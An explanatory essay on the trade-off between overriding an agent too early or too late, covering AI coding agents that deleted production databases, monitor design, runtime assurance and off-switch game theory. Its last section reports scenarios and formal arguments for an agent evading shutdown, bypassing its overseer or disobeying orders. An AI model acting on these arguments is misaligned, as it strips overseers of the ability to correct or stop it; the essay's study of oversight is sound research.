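# When an overseer should override a competent agent: the trade-off between stepping in too early and too late

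## What makes overriding a competent agent hard

An overseer watches what an agent does and steps in when it goes wrong. The agent may be a trainee surgeon, an autopilot or an AI program that carries out long tasks on a computer, and the overseer may be a person or another program. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. Deciding whether to override an agent is easy if it usually fails, but becomes difficult when it is good at its job.

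### A migration in 40 steps

Suppose a company has told a coding agent (an AI program that writes and runs commands by itself) to move the customer database from an old server to a new one. The job has 40 steps, and an engineer watches the commands as they appear. The first 22 steps go well, but at step 23 the agent prepares to delete a table called "customers_old". The table could be a spare copy that the agent made at step 9 and no longer needs, or it could be the company's only complete list of customers. The engineer can't tell from the name, and the agent is about to run the command.

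An *override* is when an overseer stops, reverses or replaces what an agent is doing. The engineer could kill the process, restore the table afterwards, or replace the agent's command with a different one. This is a *needless override* if the table was a spare copy and the rest of the job would have gone well. It is a *late override* if the table was the only copy and the engineer acts after it can no longer be recovered.

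An override is in time only if it starts by the *latest useful moment*, the last point at which starting it still prevents the harm, given how long it takes. If the deletion becomes final at 15:00:30 and a stop command needs ten seconds to reach the agent and halt it, the latest useful moment is 15:00:20, and an engineer who reacts at 15:00:25 is too late. The *detection delay*, the time or number of steps between the agent's mistake and the overseer noticing it, reduces the time left to act before that moment. If the agent made the real mistake at step 9, when it copied only half the rows, the delay is already 14 steps when the engineer suspects a problem at step 23.

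Backups can extend the time in which an override is still useful. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, wiped a database directory on the wrong server. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the engineer killed the process a second or two after noticing, but about 300 GB was already gone. (The engineer was stopping their own command, though the timing works the same way.) The company could restore older records from a snapshot someone had taken about six hours earlier for an unrelated test, but copying them took around 18 hours. The stop came too late to save comments and accounts created after the snapshot.

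The margin can also shrink to nothing. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software firm, along with the backups. The deletion took one call to the firm's cloud provider and nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. An overseer can usefully intervene in a step like that only before it begins. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which classifies 695 reported incidents, puts such cases in a category called "no timely intervention", separate from failed stops, where someone tries to halt the agent but it carries on.

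Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause problems. At step 23, half the tables may be on the new server while the company's website still reads from the old one. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that a kill-switch requires someone to specify in advance which events trigger it, and that a rollback requires a defined safe state to return to. Herrmann (2025), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, wants interventions to be temporary exceptions from which the machine can resume, as when a driver pauses automatic parking until a group of small children has passed. A migration can be paused this way only at some steps.

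A real case from February 2026 comes close to the example. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, by the engineer Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), describes his use of the agent Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure according to a stored record of what exists. Grigorev noticed a long list of new resources that made no sense, stopped the agent, and found that the stored record was still on his old computer. That override was sound, but it left half-created duplicates behind. The agent began removing them, then said it would use Terraform's "destroy" command because this would be cleaner. That seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it run. By then the agent had loaded the old record, which listed a live course platform, and the command destroyed the platform and its database. Amazon's support staff restored the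 data a day later. The step that had alarmed Grigorev did far less harm than the one he allowed, which looked like routine cleanup.

### Why competence makes the decision harder

The first difficulty comes from the *base rate*, which is how often the agent goes wrong overall, regardless of warning signs. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 migrations end in disaster, each after one alarmingement step. Of the 990 that go well, one in ten also contains a step that looks alarming. The engineer then sees 109 alarming steps, of which only 10 precede a disaster, so stopping at every one would be wrong about ten times in eleven.

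If the agent improves until only one migration in 1,000 fails, but the good runs look just as odd as before, there are about 100 false alarms for each true one. Each alarm is therefore less believable than it was before the agent improved. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that every disaster gives a warning. The engineer may still have good reason to step in, since losing a customer list may be far worse than wasting an evening. How likely disaster must be to justify stopping the agent depends on the ratio of those losses.

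The agent may also know things that the overseer does not. By step 23 it has read the tables and the logs, while the engineer has only seen commands go by. Mitchell and colleagues say an overseer would have to follow the agent's written reasoning, the tools it picks, the inputs it gives them and its changes of plan, all arriving faster than a person can properly review. Grigorev's agent had advised him to keep his new website separate from the course platform, and he overruled it to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month. Yet the same agent later ran the destructive command. An agent can be better informed than its overseer in general and still be wrong on the point that matters, and it is hard to tell from outside whether a surprising step is well founded.

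### Bainbridge's ironies

Overseeing a competent agent can also weaken the overseer's own abilities. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), an early paper on this problem, is about industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Engineers usually automate whatever they can and leave a human operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argues that this arrangement wears away the abilities the operator needs for that job.

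Operators who only monitor a process lose their manual skill first. A practised operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions. After months of only watching, an operator overshoots, corrects, overshoots again, and then cannot tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or a clumsy correction. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual when they have less. Their knowledge of how the process behaves fades in a similar way, because people recall well what they use often. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

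An overseer also needs to know the present state of the work. She observed that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must act at once doesn't have that time. Similarly, the engineer who looks up from other work at step 23 can see the commands on the screen but lacks a sense of where the job stands.

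Monitoring, the job left to the human, is hard partly because people attend poorly to a display on which little happens, an effect experimenters have measured. Bainbridge saw a deeper problem. If a company installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the decisions, it is unclear by what standard a human should decide which of the computer's decisions to accept. She called this an "impossible task". Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training the humans.

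She suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. Manual shut-down suits a process that can be left alone for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For failures that unfold within seconds, she insisted on a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. By this standard, a nine-second deletion is too fast for manual shut-down.

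Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, and much of it fits, but not all. Bainbridge wrote about trained operators and machines with fixed functions, whereas the person overseeing a coding agent is often just its user, who sometimes has no skill in the task to lose. An engineer who still writes code every day may also stay in practice. Bainbridge reasons from a small number of studies and plant examples, which give grounds for expecting skills to decay but not for estimating how fast.

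### Three ways of arranging oversight

How the engineer errs depends a good deal on what happens if the engineer does nothing.

Under *step-by-step approval* the agent waits for consent before each action, or before each action of a given kind, such as deletions. If nobody responds, the job stops. Needless overrides are the likely error, since the engineer gets up to 40 chances to refuse a sound step. The agent also has to work at a pace that a person can follow. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for building software around AI agents, adds that very frequent or hurried requests make the review worse. Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue" for users who stop paying attention to what they approve. An engineer who approves steps without checking them can override too late, as under any other arrangement. Wang and colleagues note similar failures, in which the agent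 may skip the checkpoint or the designers may have put none before the operation that mattered.

Under *monitoring with intervention*, the agent proceeds unless the overseer stops it. The company avoids most of the interruptions, but the override may come too late, because the engineer has to notice the problem, judge it and act while stepping in can still help.

In an *agent-initiated pause*, the agent stops to ask the engineer about steps it is unsure of. This uses the agent's better knowledge, and when it works, the engineer reviews only the doubtful steps. But the agent has to recognise when it is unsure. If it is confidently wrong, it doesn't ask, and the engineer overrides it late or never. If it asks about every oddity, the engineer is back to approving every step. The agent also has to wait for an answer, whereas Grigorev's agent announced its change of plan and then went ahead.

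Real systems mix these approaches. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) lists the controls found in coding agents: approval prompts, permission modes, lists of allowed and forbidden commands, and flags that turn the prompts off. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls approval checkpoints "in-the-loop" and monitoring "on-the-loop". It also recommends that developers build in ways for an agent to pause and request human input.

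### What an override costs

An override causes an immediate loss. If the agent would have finished a database migration, the company loses the finished work, pays someone to sort out the half-moved tables, and waits. The overseer has to weigh this loss against the harm the override prevents, which may be nothing or may be the loss of the whole database. Some experimenters include both sides in the overseer's instructions. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), a test of AI supervisors over AI agents doing simulated office work, the prompt warns that disrupting an agent that would have succeeded counts against the supervisor, and so does letting an agent make a mistake.

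Overriding an agent can also harm its later conduct and its *discretion*, the room it has to act on its own judgement, and this harm is harder to see. A human subordinate whose boss keeps stepping in may start to ask about everything. In a machine that learns from its episodes, the effect comes through training. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a robot whose grasp starts to slip before a person completes the lift. If training then credits the whole episode as a success, it rewards the action that needed correcting. The paper also warns that if the trigger for human takeover is too cautious, the robot can end up learning little about the limits of its own competence.

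Many coding agents do not learn from a single job, so an override affects their later discretion through the people who set their permissions. The Singapore Consensus would relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". If someone then logs a needless override as the agent's fault, the agent will be given less autonomy than it deserves. Waiting too long also reduces an agent's discretion, often more severely. After losing his database, Grigorev took away his agent's permission to execute anything and began running every command himself.

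Despite these costs, intervening gives the overseer practice, and Herrmann values it as a way to find out how reliable the machine is. But he is clear that a system that needs routine intervention should be replaced or reconfigured.

### What each kind of evidence can show

An override usually prevents anyone from finding out whether it was needed. Once the engineer stops the migration at step 23, nobody can see how steps 24 to 40 would have gone. Anyone gathering evidence on when to override has to work around this problem.

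Formal models avoid the problem of not seeing the outcome of the choice not made by assuming the probabilities and losses. They can show when stepping in would be worthwhile under those assumptions, but not that any real overseer's situation matches them. Experiments can recover the missing outcome, for instance by counterfactual replay, in which the experimenter reruns the same episode with one thing changed, but they are often unrealistic. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, complain that controlled studies of AI oversight mostly set artificial checking tasks and use proxy measures.

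Usage logs show how often people override real agents and at what point, and they cover far more cases than a laboratory could stage, but they do not show whether stopping the agent was right. Interviews can supply the overseer's reasons, though the samples are small and depend on who agrees to talk. For example, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company.

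Case reports give detailed timing, sometimes to the second, but they lean heavily towards disasters. Wang and colleagues left out any incident in which the agent caused no failure or harm. That rule suits their purpose, but it excludes cases such as an engineer stopping a migration that was going well. They also warn that their counts reflect what was reported, not how common anything is. Accounts of the same event can also disagree about where it went wrong. Fortune (2026) traced Grigorev's loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, while Grigorev blamed his decision to let the agent run the commands at all. Product documentation and laws record when someone decided an overseer should step in, but they don't show whether overseers can do so in time.

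## Theory of when to step in

At step 23 the engineer can't tell whether the agent is about to delete a spare copy or the only customer list. Decision theory offers a way to choose despite this uncertainty. The engineer estimates the probability that the agent is about to delete the only list, how bad it would be to let that happen, and how bad it would be to step in needlessly. The simplest version assumes that the engineer chooses once and will get no further information.

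### The cost threshold

Let p be the probability that the run will fail if the engineer leaves it alone. Let C be the loss from a needless override, measured here in hours of work. Let L be the net loss that a needed override prevents, which is the loss from the failure minus whatever the company still loses after the override. If losing the customer list would take up 210 hours of work, and stopping the agent in time still leaves ten hours of repairs, L is 200 hours.

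Overriding wastes C whenever the run would have gone well, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Letting the agent continue gives up L whenever the run would have failed, at an expected cost of p × L. The engineer should override when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L).

The general rule behind the decision to step in, given in Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss.

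If C is one hour and L is 200 hours, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%. An engineer who is 99% sure that the deletion is harmless should still stop it. If a needless override wastes 50 hours, perhaps because the half-moved tables take a week to sort out, the threshold rises to 20%. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives lift doors as a case where false alarms matter little. The doors must not miss a person standing in the way, and if they stop for nothing, people can almost always take the stairs.

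C also has to include any damage the override does to a run that was going well. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) examines the trade-off between this disruption and recovery in AI agents.

L is easy to get wrong because a high chance of failure does not mean that an override would help. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying AI agents' runs in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. From the same point in each run, they compared letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, and quitting. When a monitor's failure score was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. Where quitting was best, the run could no longer be rescued, so L was zero or less. The failure score could not separate these cases from those where handing over was best. Recalibrating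 a confidence score to match real failure rates much more closely did not improve the decisions.

Training the same kind of monitor to predict the value of a handover, instead of the chance of failure, cut the average shortfall from the best available choice from 0.513 to 0.094 in a comparison that used an idealised expert. Another test used 300 new tasks and a stronger AI model as the expert. A monitor trained on the outcomes of interventions handed over in 35% of runs, with a success rate of 45%. A monitor that reacted to predicted failure handed over in 48% of runs, with a success rate of 37%. These agents failed more often than not, even with help, so the sizes of the gains may not carry over to a competent agent. The point about L still applies to a competent agent because it follows from the definition.

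### What base rates do to an alarm

The engineer rarely knows p directly. More often, a monitor raises an alarm, and the engineer has to calculate p from how often the agent fails and how reliable the alarm is.

Suppose the company runs 1,000 migrations, of which 1% fail. The monitor catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the good runs. It raises nine true alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of the alarms are real. With C at one hour and L at 200 hours, that is 30 times the threshold of 0.5%, so the engineer should act on every alarm even though most are false.

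| Policy over 1,000 runs | Needless overrides | Failures not averted | Avoidable cost in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never override | 0 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Override every run | 990 | 0 | 990 |
| Override on an alarm | about 50 | 1 | about 250 |

Without a monitor, stopping every run would lead to a smaller expected loss than stopping none, because the 1% base rate of failure is above the 0.5% threshold for stepping in. That would be a reason not to use the agent for this job. The monitor makes the agent usable mostly because only about one in 940 of the runs it doesn't flag fails, which is well below the threshold.

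The result depends on the hours at stake and on how good the agent is. With C at 50 hours, the threshold is 20%, and the engineer should let the agent carry on despite the alarm. An alarm from this monitor is 18 times as likely in a failing run as in a good one (90% divided by 5%), so it multiplies the odds of failure by 18. Once the agent fails less than about once in 3,600 runs, the probability of failure is below 0.5% even after an alarm, and acting on the alarm loses more time than it saves on average. Cutting false alarms from 5% of good runs to 0.5% would keep the alarm useful down to about one failure in 36,000 runs. A company that keeps improving its agent therefore has to improve the monitor too, or the alarms will eventually stop being worth acting on.

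All this arithmetic assumes that the engineer treats the fiftieth false alarm with the same care as the first.

### Adding up evidence during a run

As an engineer watches an agent take 40 steps, weak signs can add up. One failed command means little, but five in a row suggest that something has changed. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) sets out the standard version, in which observations follow one probability distribution until an unknown moment and a different one afterwards. The observer wants to raise the alarm soon after the change but rarely before it.

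The field began with quality control. Walter Shewhart's control chart raises an alarm when a single measurement falls outside set limits. It doesn't use earlier measurements, so it can be very slow to detect a small change. E. S. Page's CUSUM (cumulative sum) method keeps a running total of the evidence instead.

Suppose a monitor scores each step of the migration for oddness. The scores vary around 0 in a healthy run and around 1 after the agent has gone wrong, both with a standard deviation of 1. For each score, the monitor calculates how many times more likely that score is if the agent has gone wrong than if it is healthy, and takes the natural logarithm of that ratio. For these two distributions, the result is the score minus 0.5. The monitor adds this to a running sum, resets the sum to zero if it turns negative, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a chosen level.

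Here is an invented stretch of the migration, in which the agent goes wrong at step 9 by copying only half the rows:

| Step | Oddness score | Evidence | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| 8 | −1.1 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 9 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 11 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.1 |

The score of 0.9 at step 6 does not trigger an intervention, because ordinary steps soon cancel it. Without the return to zero, a long healthy stretch would push the sum far below zero, and the agent could misbehave for many steps before the sum climbed back.

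The alarm level sets the trade-off between early and late. Let G be the average number of steps between false alarms while the agent is healthy. If the monitor's designer sets the level at ln(G), the natural logarithm of G, false alarms will come no more often than that on average. Let I be the average evidence gained per step after the change, here 0.5. The sum then climbs by about I each step and has to reach ln(G), so to a first approximation

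detection delay ≈ ln(G) / I.

With G at 1,000 steps, or one false alarm in about 25 migrations, the delay is about 14 steps. An agent that goes wrong at step 9 would set off the alarm around step 22, just before it deletes the table. With G at 10,000, the delay is about 18 steps, and the alarm comes after the deletion. If the harm becomes final ten steps after the mistake, ln(G) can be at most 5, so G can be at most about 150. The engineer would then get a false alarm in roughly every fourth migration. Many alarms would still come too late, because the ten-step delay is only an average.

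Better evidence helps far more than a better-chosen alarm level. If a new monitor doubled I to 1, G could rise from about 150 to about 22,000 under the same ten-step limit.

CUSUM does not use the base rate, which is how likely the change is at each step. In 1963, Albert Shiryaev studied the case in which the observer knows this rate and keeps a running estimate of the probability that the change has already happened. Before each new observation, the observer raises the estimate slightly to allow for a change at that step, then uses Bayes' rule to update it on the observation. Shiryaev proved that raising the alarm when this probability crosses a fixed level gives the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm.

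His version shows how an agent's competence delays detection. If 1% of 40-step migrations fail, the agent has about a one in 4,000 chance of going wrong at each step. By step 9, the probability that it has gone wrong is only about 0.2% before the monitor looks at any scores. At half a unit of evidence per step, raising that probability to 50% takes about 12 steps. If the agent fails a tenth as often, it takes about five more.

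Gary Lorden's 1971 formulation does not require a known failure rate. It measures the worst-case delay over every moment when the change could come and every possible history before it. Lorden showed that CUSUM comes close to the best possible delay on this measure when false alarms are very rare, and George Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal. Veeravalli and Banerjee note that the measure can be called somewhat pessimistic. But Moustakides also found that it describes an adversary who watches the observations and picks the worst moment for the change, which seems more plausible if an attacker has taken over the agent and can see the monitor's scores.

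The delay formula is a first-order estimate, and Veeravalli and Banerjee warn that such estimates can be poor unless false alarms are very rare. They simulated Shiryaev's method on the same two distributions as in the example above. With a false-alarm probability of about 0.06%, the average delay was 18.6 steps, while the formula gives about 15, a difference that matters to an engineer with only ten steps to spare.

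A more serious difficulty is that the basic methods need to know what the observations look like before and after the change. The company can learn the healthy pattern from past migrations, but failures are rare and may all look different. One remedy is to compute the sum for many possible kinds of failure and use whichever fits best. In theory, this slows detection only slightly when false alarms are rare, though it generally requires storing and reprocessing the whole history. For AI agents, *Learn then Bet* (2026) learns rules for intervening and applies them through a sequential test, in which evidence against a healthy run builds up like a gambler's winnings, to control false alarms. However, a monitor can stay within its limit on false alarms and still detect a failure too late.

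Sometimes the signs are too faint for an overseer to detect in time. In one of Veeravalli and Banerjee's illustrations, the average of the observations moves from 0 to 0.1, a change too small to see by eye, and detecting it takes about 500 observations. A 40-step migration would be over long before that. In some failures, like the single command that destroyed Grigorev's database, there is no series of odd steps for the overseer to add up.

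### When waiting has value

Following the one-shot rule can mean stopping too early, because the rule leaves out the option of waiting to learn more. Suppose the engineer becomes suspicious at step 20 and puts the chance that the agent will delete the only customer list at 2%. That is above the 0.5% threshold, so under the one-shot rule the engineer should stop the agent at once, at an expected loss of 0.98 hours. But steps 21 and 22 only read tables, and their output will show whether a full copy exists. If the engineer can still stop the agent before step 23, waiting for that output loses nothing and makes it possible to avoid a needless override.

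Suppose that waiting adds x hours of damage if the agent has gone wrong. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.02 × x hours. Waiting can save at most 0.98 hours, the expected loss from a needless override, and it saves that much only if the new evidence settles whether the agent has gone wrong. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if x is less than 49. If the next step is the deletion, x is the full 200 and the expected loss is four hours, so the engineer should stop the agent at once, however informative the next output would be.

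In general, waiting can be worthwhile only if x is less than C × (1 − p) / p. This limit falls from nine hours at a 10% chance of failure to one hour at 50%.

In Shiryaev's problem, the observer makes the same comparison at every step. As Veeravalli and Banerjee present it, stopping now has an expected loss of λ × (1 − p), where p is the probability that trouble has already begun and λ is the penalty for a false alarm, measured in steps of delay. Continuing has an expected loss of p, for one more step of possible undetected trouble, plus the expected loss from making the best decision after the next observation. The observer stops when stopping has the lower expected loss. The second part of the loss from continuing accounts for the value of waiting, because the next observation may make the right choice clearer.

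In that model, each step of delay does the same amount of harm. In the migration, however, 22 steps may do damage that a backup can repair before the next does irreparable damage. With a fixed alarm level, the engineer would stop the agent too readily during the harmless steps and not readily enough just before the deletion. The level of suspicion at which the engineer steps in should therefore depend on what the agent is about to do. *AgentTether* (2026), a monitor for AI agents, applies a version of this idea. It compares each action with the purpose of the task and reacts most readily to a mismatch when the action is destructive, and least readily when the agent is only gathering information. However, it runs its checks after a tool has finished or the agent has written a response, so a single irreversible command could be complete before it is checked.

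An overseer can also make waiting less harmful. If the software holds a deletion for a few minutes while the engineer counts the rows in the new table, x stays near zero and the only downside is a short delay. A tested backup has much the same effect. Neither helps once an action as fast as the PocketOS deletion is under way.

### The Simplex architecture and recoverable states

Control engineers have gone further and designed systems that step in only when recovery is about to become impossible. This approach is called runtime assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. A high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified runs the system, while a simpler, trusted controller stands by. The trusted controller takes over only when the system would otherwise become unrecoverable, as when Auto GCAS pulls an F-16 fighter out of a dive. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture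 for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the trusted controller as one certified in advance to keep the system within a safe region.

Hobbs and colleagues explain the idea with a car heading for a wall. The car is in an allowed state until it hits the wall, but in some allowed states it can no longer avoid a crash. The highest speed from which it can stop in time is the square root of 2 × braking × distance. If the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared and is 25 metres from the wall, that speed is 20 metres per second. At 22 metres per second it is still in an allowed state, but it will crash whatever the driver does. The last useful moment to step in is when the car reaches the limit of the states from which it can still stop, and engineers can calculate that limit without knowing why the driver is going so fast.

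The monitor applies this at every step:

1. It takes the action that the main controller wants and computes the state to which it would lead.
2. If the system could still recover from that state, the action goes ahead unchanged.
3. If not, the trusted controller acts instead. The system is still in a recoverable state at this point, so the trusted controller can keep it safe.

For a simple system, engineers can map the recoverable states in advance. For a complicated one, the monitor can simulate the trusted controller from the proposed next state and check that the system stays within all limits and reaches a known safe condition, such as a parked car or an aircraft flying in a circle.

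This arrangement avoids much of the difficulty in the earlier rules. The monitor does not need a base rate or an estimate of whether the main controller is right. The switch sits outside that controller, so it works whether or not the controller yields. The main controller can act freely inside the recoverable region, and engineers can replace it without verifying the safety mechanism again.

Engineers trade off stepping in too early against stepping in too late when they set the safety margin. A larger margin allows for more error in the model but causes more unnecessary interventions. Even before the margin is added, the calculated region from which the trusted controller can recover is often much smaller than the real one. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the freedom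 Simplex allows depends on how tightly engineers can certify this region. For mobile robots, they keep several trusted controllers and switch between them according to the situation, which gives the main controller more freedom.

The designer must also decide when the main controller gets control back. It can resume as soon as the system is safe again, but then control may switch rapidly back and forth at the safety boundary. Alternatively, the trusted controller can stay in charge until a further condition holds, such as a person reviewing the problem and handing control back.

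### Why software tasks rarely fit

Simplex works when engineers can specify which states are unacceptable, measure the present state, predict what each action will do, and supply a trusted controller that succeeds from every state they call recoverable. For a car, they can predict its motion using the laws of physics, and the trusted controller can brake. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantees fail when the real system differs significantly from the model, and that mapping the recoverable states becomes very hard as a system grows more complex.

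These requirements concern physical machines, but they also show why an open-ended software task is difficult. The state of the migration includes two servers, the website that reads from them, the company's backups and the permissions at its cloud provider. No equation predicts what an arbitrary command will do to all of these. Stopping the agent doesn't bring the system to rest either, because customers keep placing orders while half the tables are in the wrong place. If the agent has emailed those customers, no trusted controller can recall the messages.

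*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) is a small step towards handling such tasks. Most earlier work checks local safety, such as avoiding a collision or staying on the road. The framework also checks whether a high-level command would leave the vehicle able to complete its mission, reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. However, someone still has to define those conditions beforehand, and a request to "move the database and tidy up" does not include them.

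Engineers can still build something like Simplex for part of a software task. A company could let the agent change a database freely as long as a recent, tested snapshot exists outside the agent's reach, and block any command that would delete the snapshot or make it out of date. Restoring the snapshot would serve as the trusted controller. This would recover the data stored up to the time of the snapshot, but it would not recover orders recorded later or undo anything the agent did outside the database.

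The protection also depends on knowing what a command affects. At PocketOS, one call deleted the backups along with the database, so a monitor that counted on the backups would have wrongly treated the call as recoverable. A monitor can also wrongly treat a call as unrecoverable when nobody knows beforehand about a means of recovery, such as GitLab's chance snapshot.

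## Theory of when an agent should yield to its overseer

The rules so far are for the overseer, and they mostly assume that the agent stops when told to. Some agents can avoid being stopped. A coding agent with enough permissions could run the deletion before anyone expects it, or restart its job after the engineer kills it. Even an agent whose only aim is to serve the engineer might do this if it calculates that the engineer is about to make a mistake.

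### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the problem as a game between a robot and a human. The robot moves first. It can take the action it is considering without giving the human a chance to intervene, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure how good the action would be compared with switching off, which has a value of zero.

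Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.98 and −20 otherwise. Acting alone is worth 9.8 − 0.4 = 9.4 on average. If the human always judges correctly, waiting is worth 9.8, because the human allows every good action and blocks every bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot facing such a human never loses by waiting, and that it gains whenever the action could turn out either good or bad, even if the robot is nearly certain that the action is good. The robot gains because the human's choice to press the switch depends on whether the action is bad, so it would gain nothing from a switch that went off at random.

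Real overseers make mistakes. If the overseer gives the wrong answer at rate e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

9.8 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 9.8 − 10.2e.

That is more than 9.4 only if e is below about 4%. If the rare loss is 2,000 instead of 20, the comparison changes:

| Agent's choice | Average value, rare loss of 20 | Average value, rare loss of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | 9.4 | −30.2 |
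| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Defer, overseer errs 2% of the time | 9.6 | 8.8 |
| Defer, overseer errs 10% of the time | 8.8 | 4.8 |
| Defer, overseer errs 25% of the time | 7.3 | −2.7 |

With the larger loss, the agent should not act alone. It should defer to the overseer if the overseer's error rate is below about 20%, and otherwise do nothing.

A more competent agent has less reason to defer. If only 0.2% of its actions are bad and the loss is still 20, it should defer only to an overseer who is right more than 99.6% of the time. Higher stakes give it more reason to defer, so if the loss is 2,000, the same agent should defer even to an overseer who is wrong up to about 29% of the time.

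An overseer's value also depends on which kind of error it makes. When the loss is 20, an agent acting alone has an expected value of 9.4. An overseer who blocks every bad action but also 5% of the good ones lowers this to 9.3, while one who misses half the bad actions but blocks only 1% of the good ones raises it to 9.5. When the loss is 2,000, the expected value is still 9.3 with the first overseer but about −10 with the second. For a competent agent, needless overrides therefore matter more than missed bad actions when the stakes are low, but less when the stakes are high.

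Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because its task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor. Their calculations assume that the human errs mainly when little is at stake and that the robot's uncertainty follows a normal distribution. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both assumptions as typically unrealistic and solves the game for any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error.

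Designers could make an agent more willing to defer by making it less sure of what people want. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that adding more uncertainty than the evidence warrants makes the agent less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### When the agent knows better, or thinks it does

An agent that receives orders faces a similar choice. It can follow each order, or use the orders as evidence of what the human wants and act on that. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) calls the extra value from the second approach the autonomy advantage, and proves that an agent with a correct model of the human can always do at least as well as one that obeys blindly. The best possible agent obeys every order only if the human never gives a poor one. When the human's orders are worse, the agent eventually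 gains more from disobeying some of them, but it also learns what the human wants more slowly.

These results change if the agent's model of the human's preferences is wrong. In the simulations, an agent whose model left out some of what the human cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A migration agent that considers speed and storage but doesn't know about a legal duty to keep old records would treat an order to keep "customers_old" as a mistake. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model did much less harm. The agent became more obedient than necessary but still outperformed a blindly obedient one.

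Milli and colleagues also tested a safeguard in which the agent obeys its first ten orders unconditionally and checks how many it would have obeyed based on its own model. If it would have disobeyed many of them, the model is probably missing something, and the agent keeps obeying. The researchers conclude that designers should aim for agents that decide intelligently when to follow orders, but should make them err on the side of obedience for now.

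In Milli's model, the human knows what the goal is and the agent has to learn it. In practice, each side often has information that the other lacks. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, illustrate this with a person who wants an AI agent to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The agent knows whether the deletion code is legacy code written for 1.0 or modern code written for 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

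| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the agent always asks, a person with version 1.0 should refuse, because +3 and −5 average below zero, and a person with version 2.0 should agree. The average payoff is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person can then infer from being asked that the code is modern. The agent should sometimes bypass the person here even though the person reasons perfectly and they both want the same result.

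Garber and colleagues show that one side can make all the decisions if it knows everything the other side knows, or if the other side can pass on everything it has observed. When neither condition holds, giving the human more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount, can mean that the agent defers less under the best plan. Better logs for the engineer would never lower the best payoff the pair can reach, but they might not lead the agent to ask more often.

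*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) raises the more basic objection that an agent may have reason not to defer if its overseer's answers could be wrong. For example, an AI assistant might believe that a hotel booking would be worth between −10 and +90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if the answer is always correct. But the assistant might mishear, or the user might lie or be self-deceived. If such errors occur more than about 1.2% of the time, booking without asking is better.

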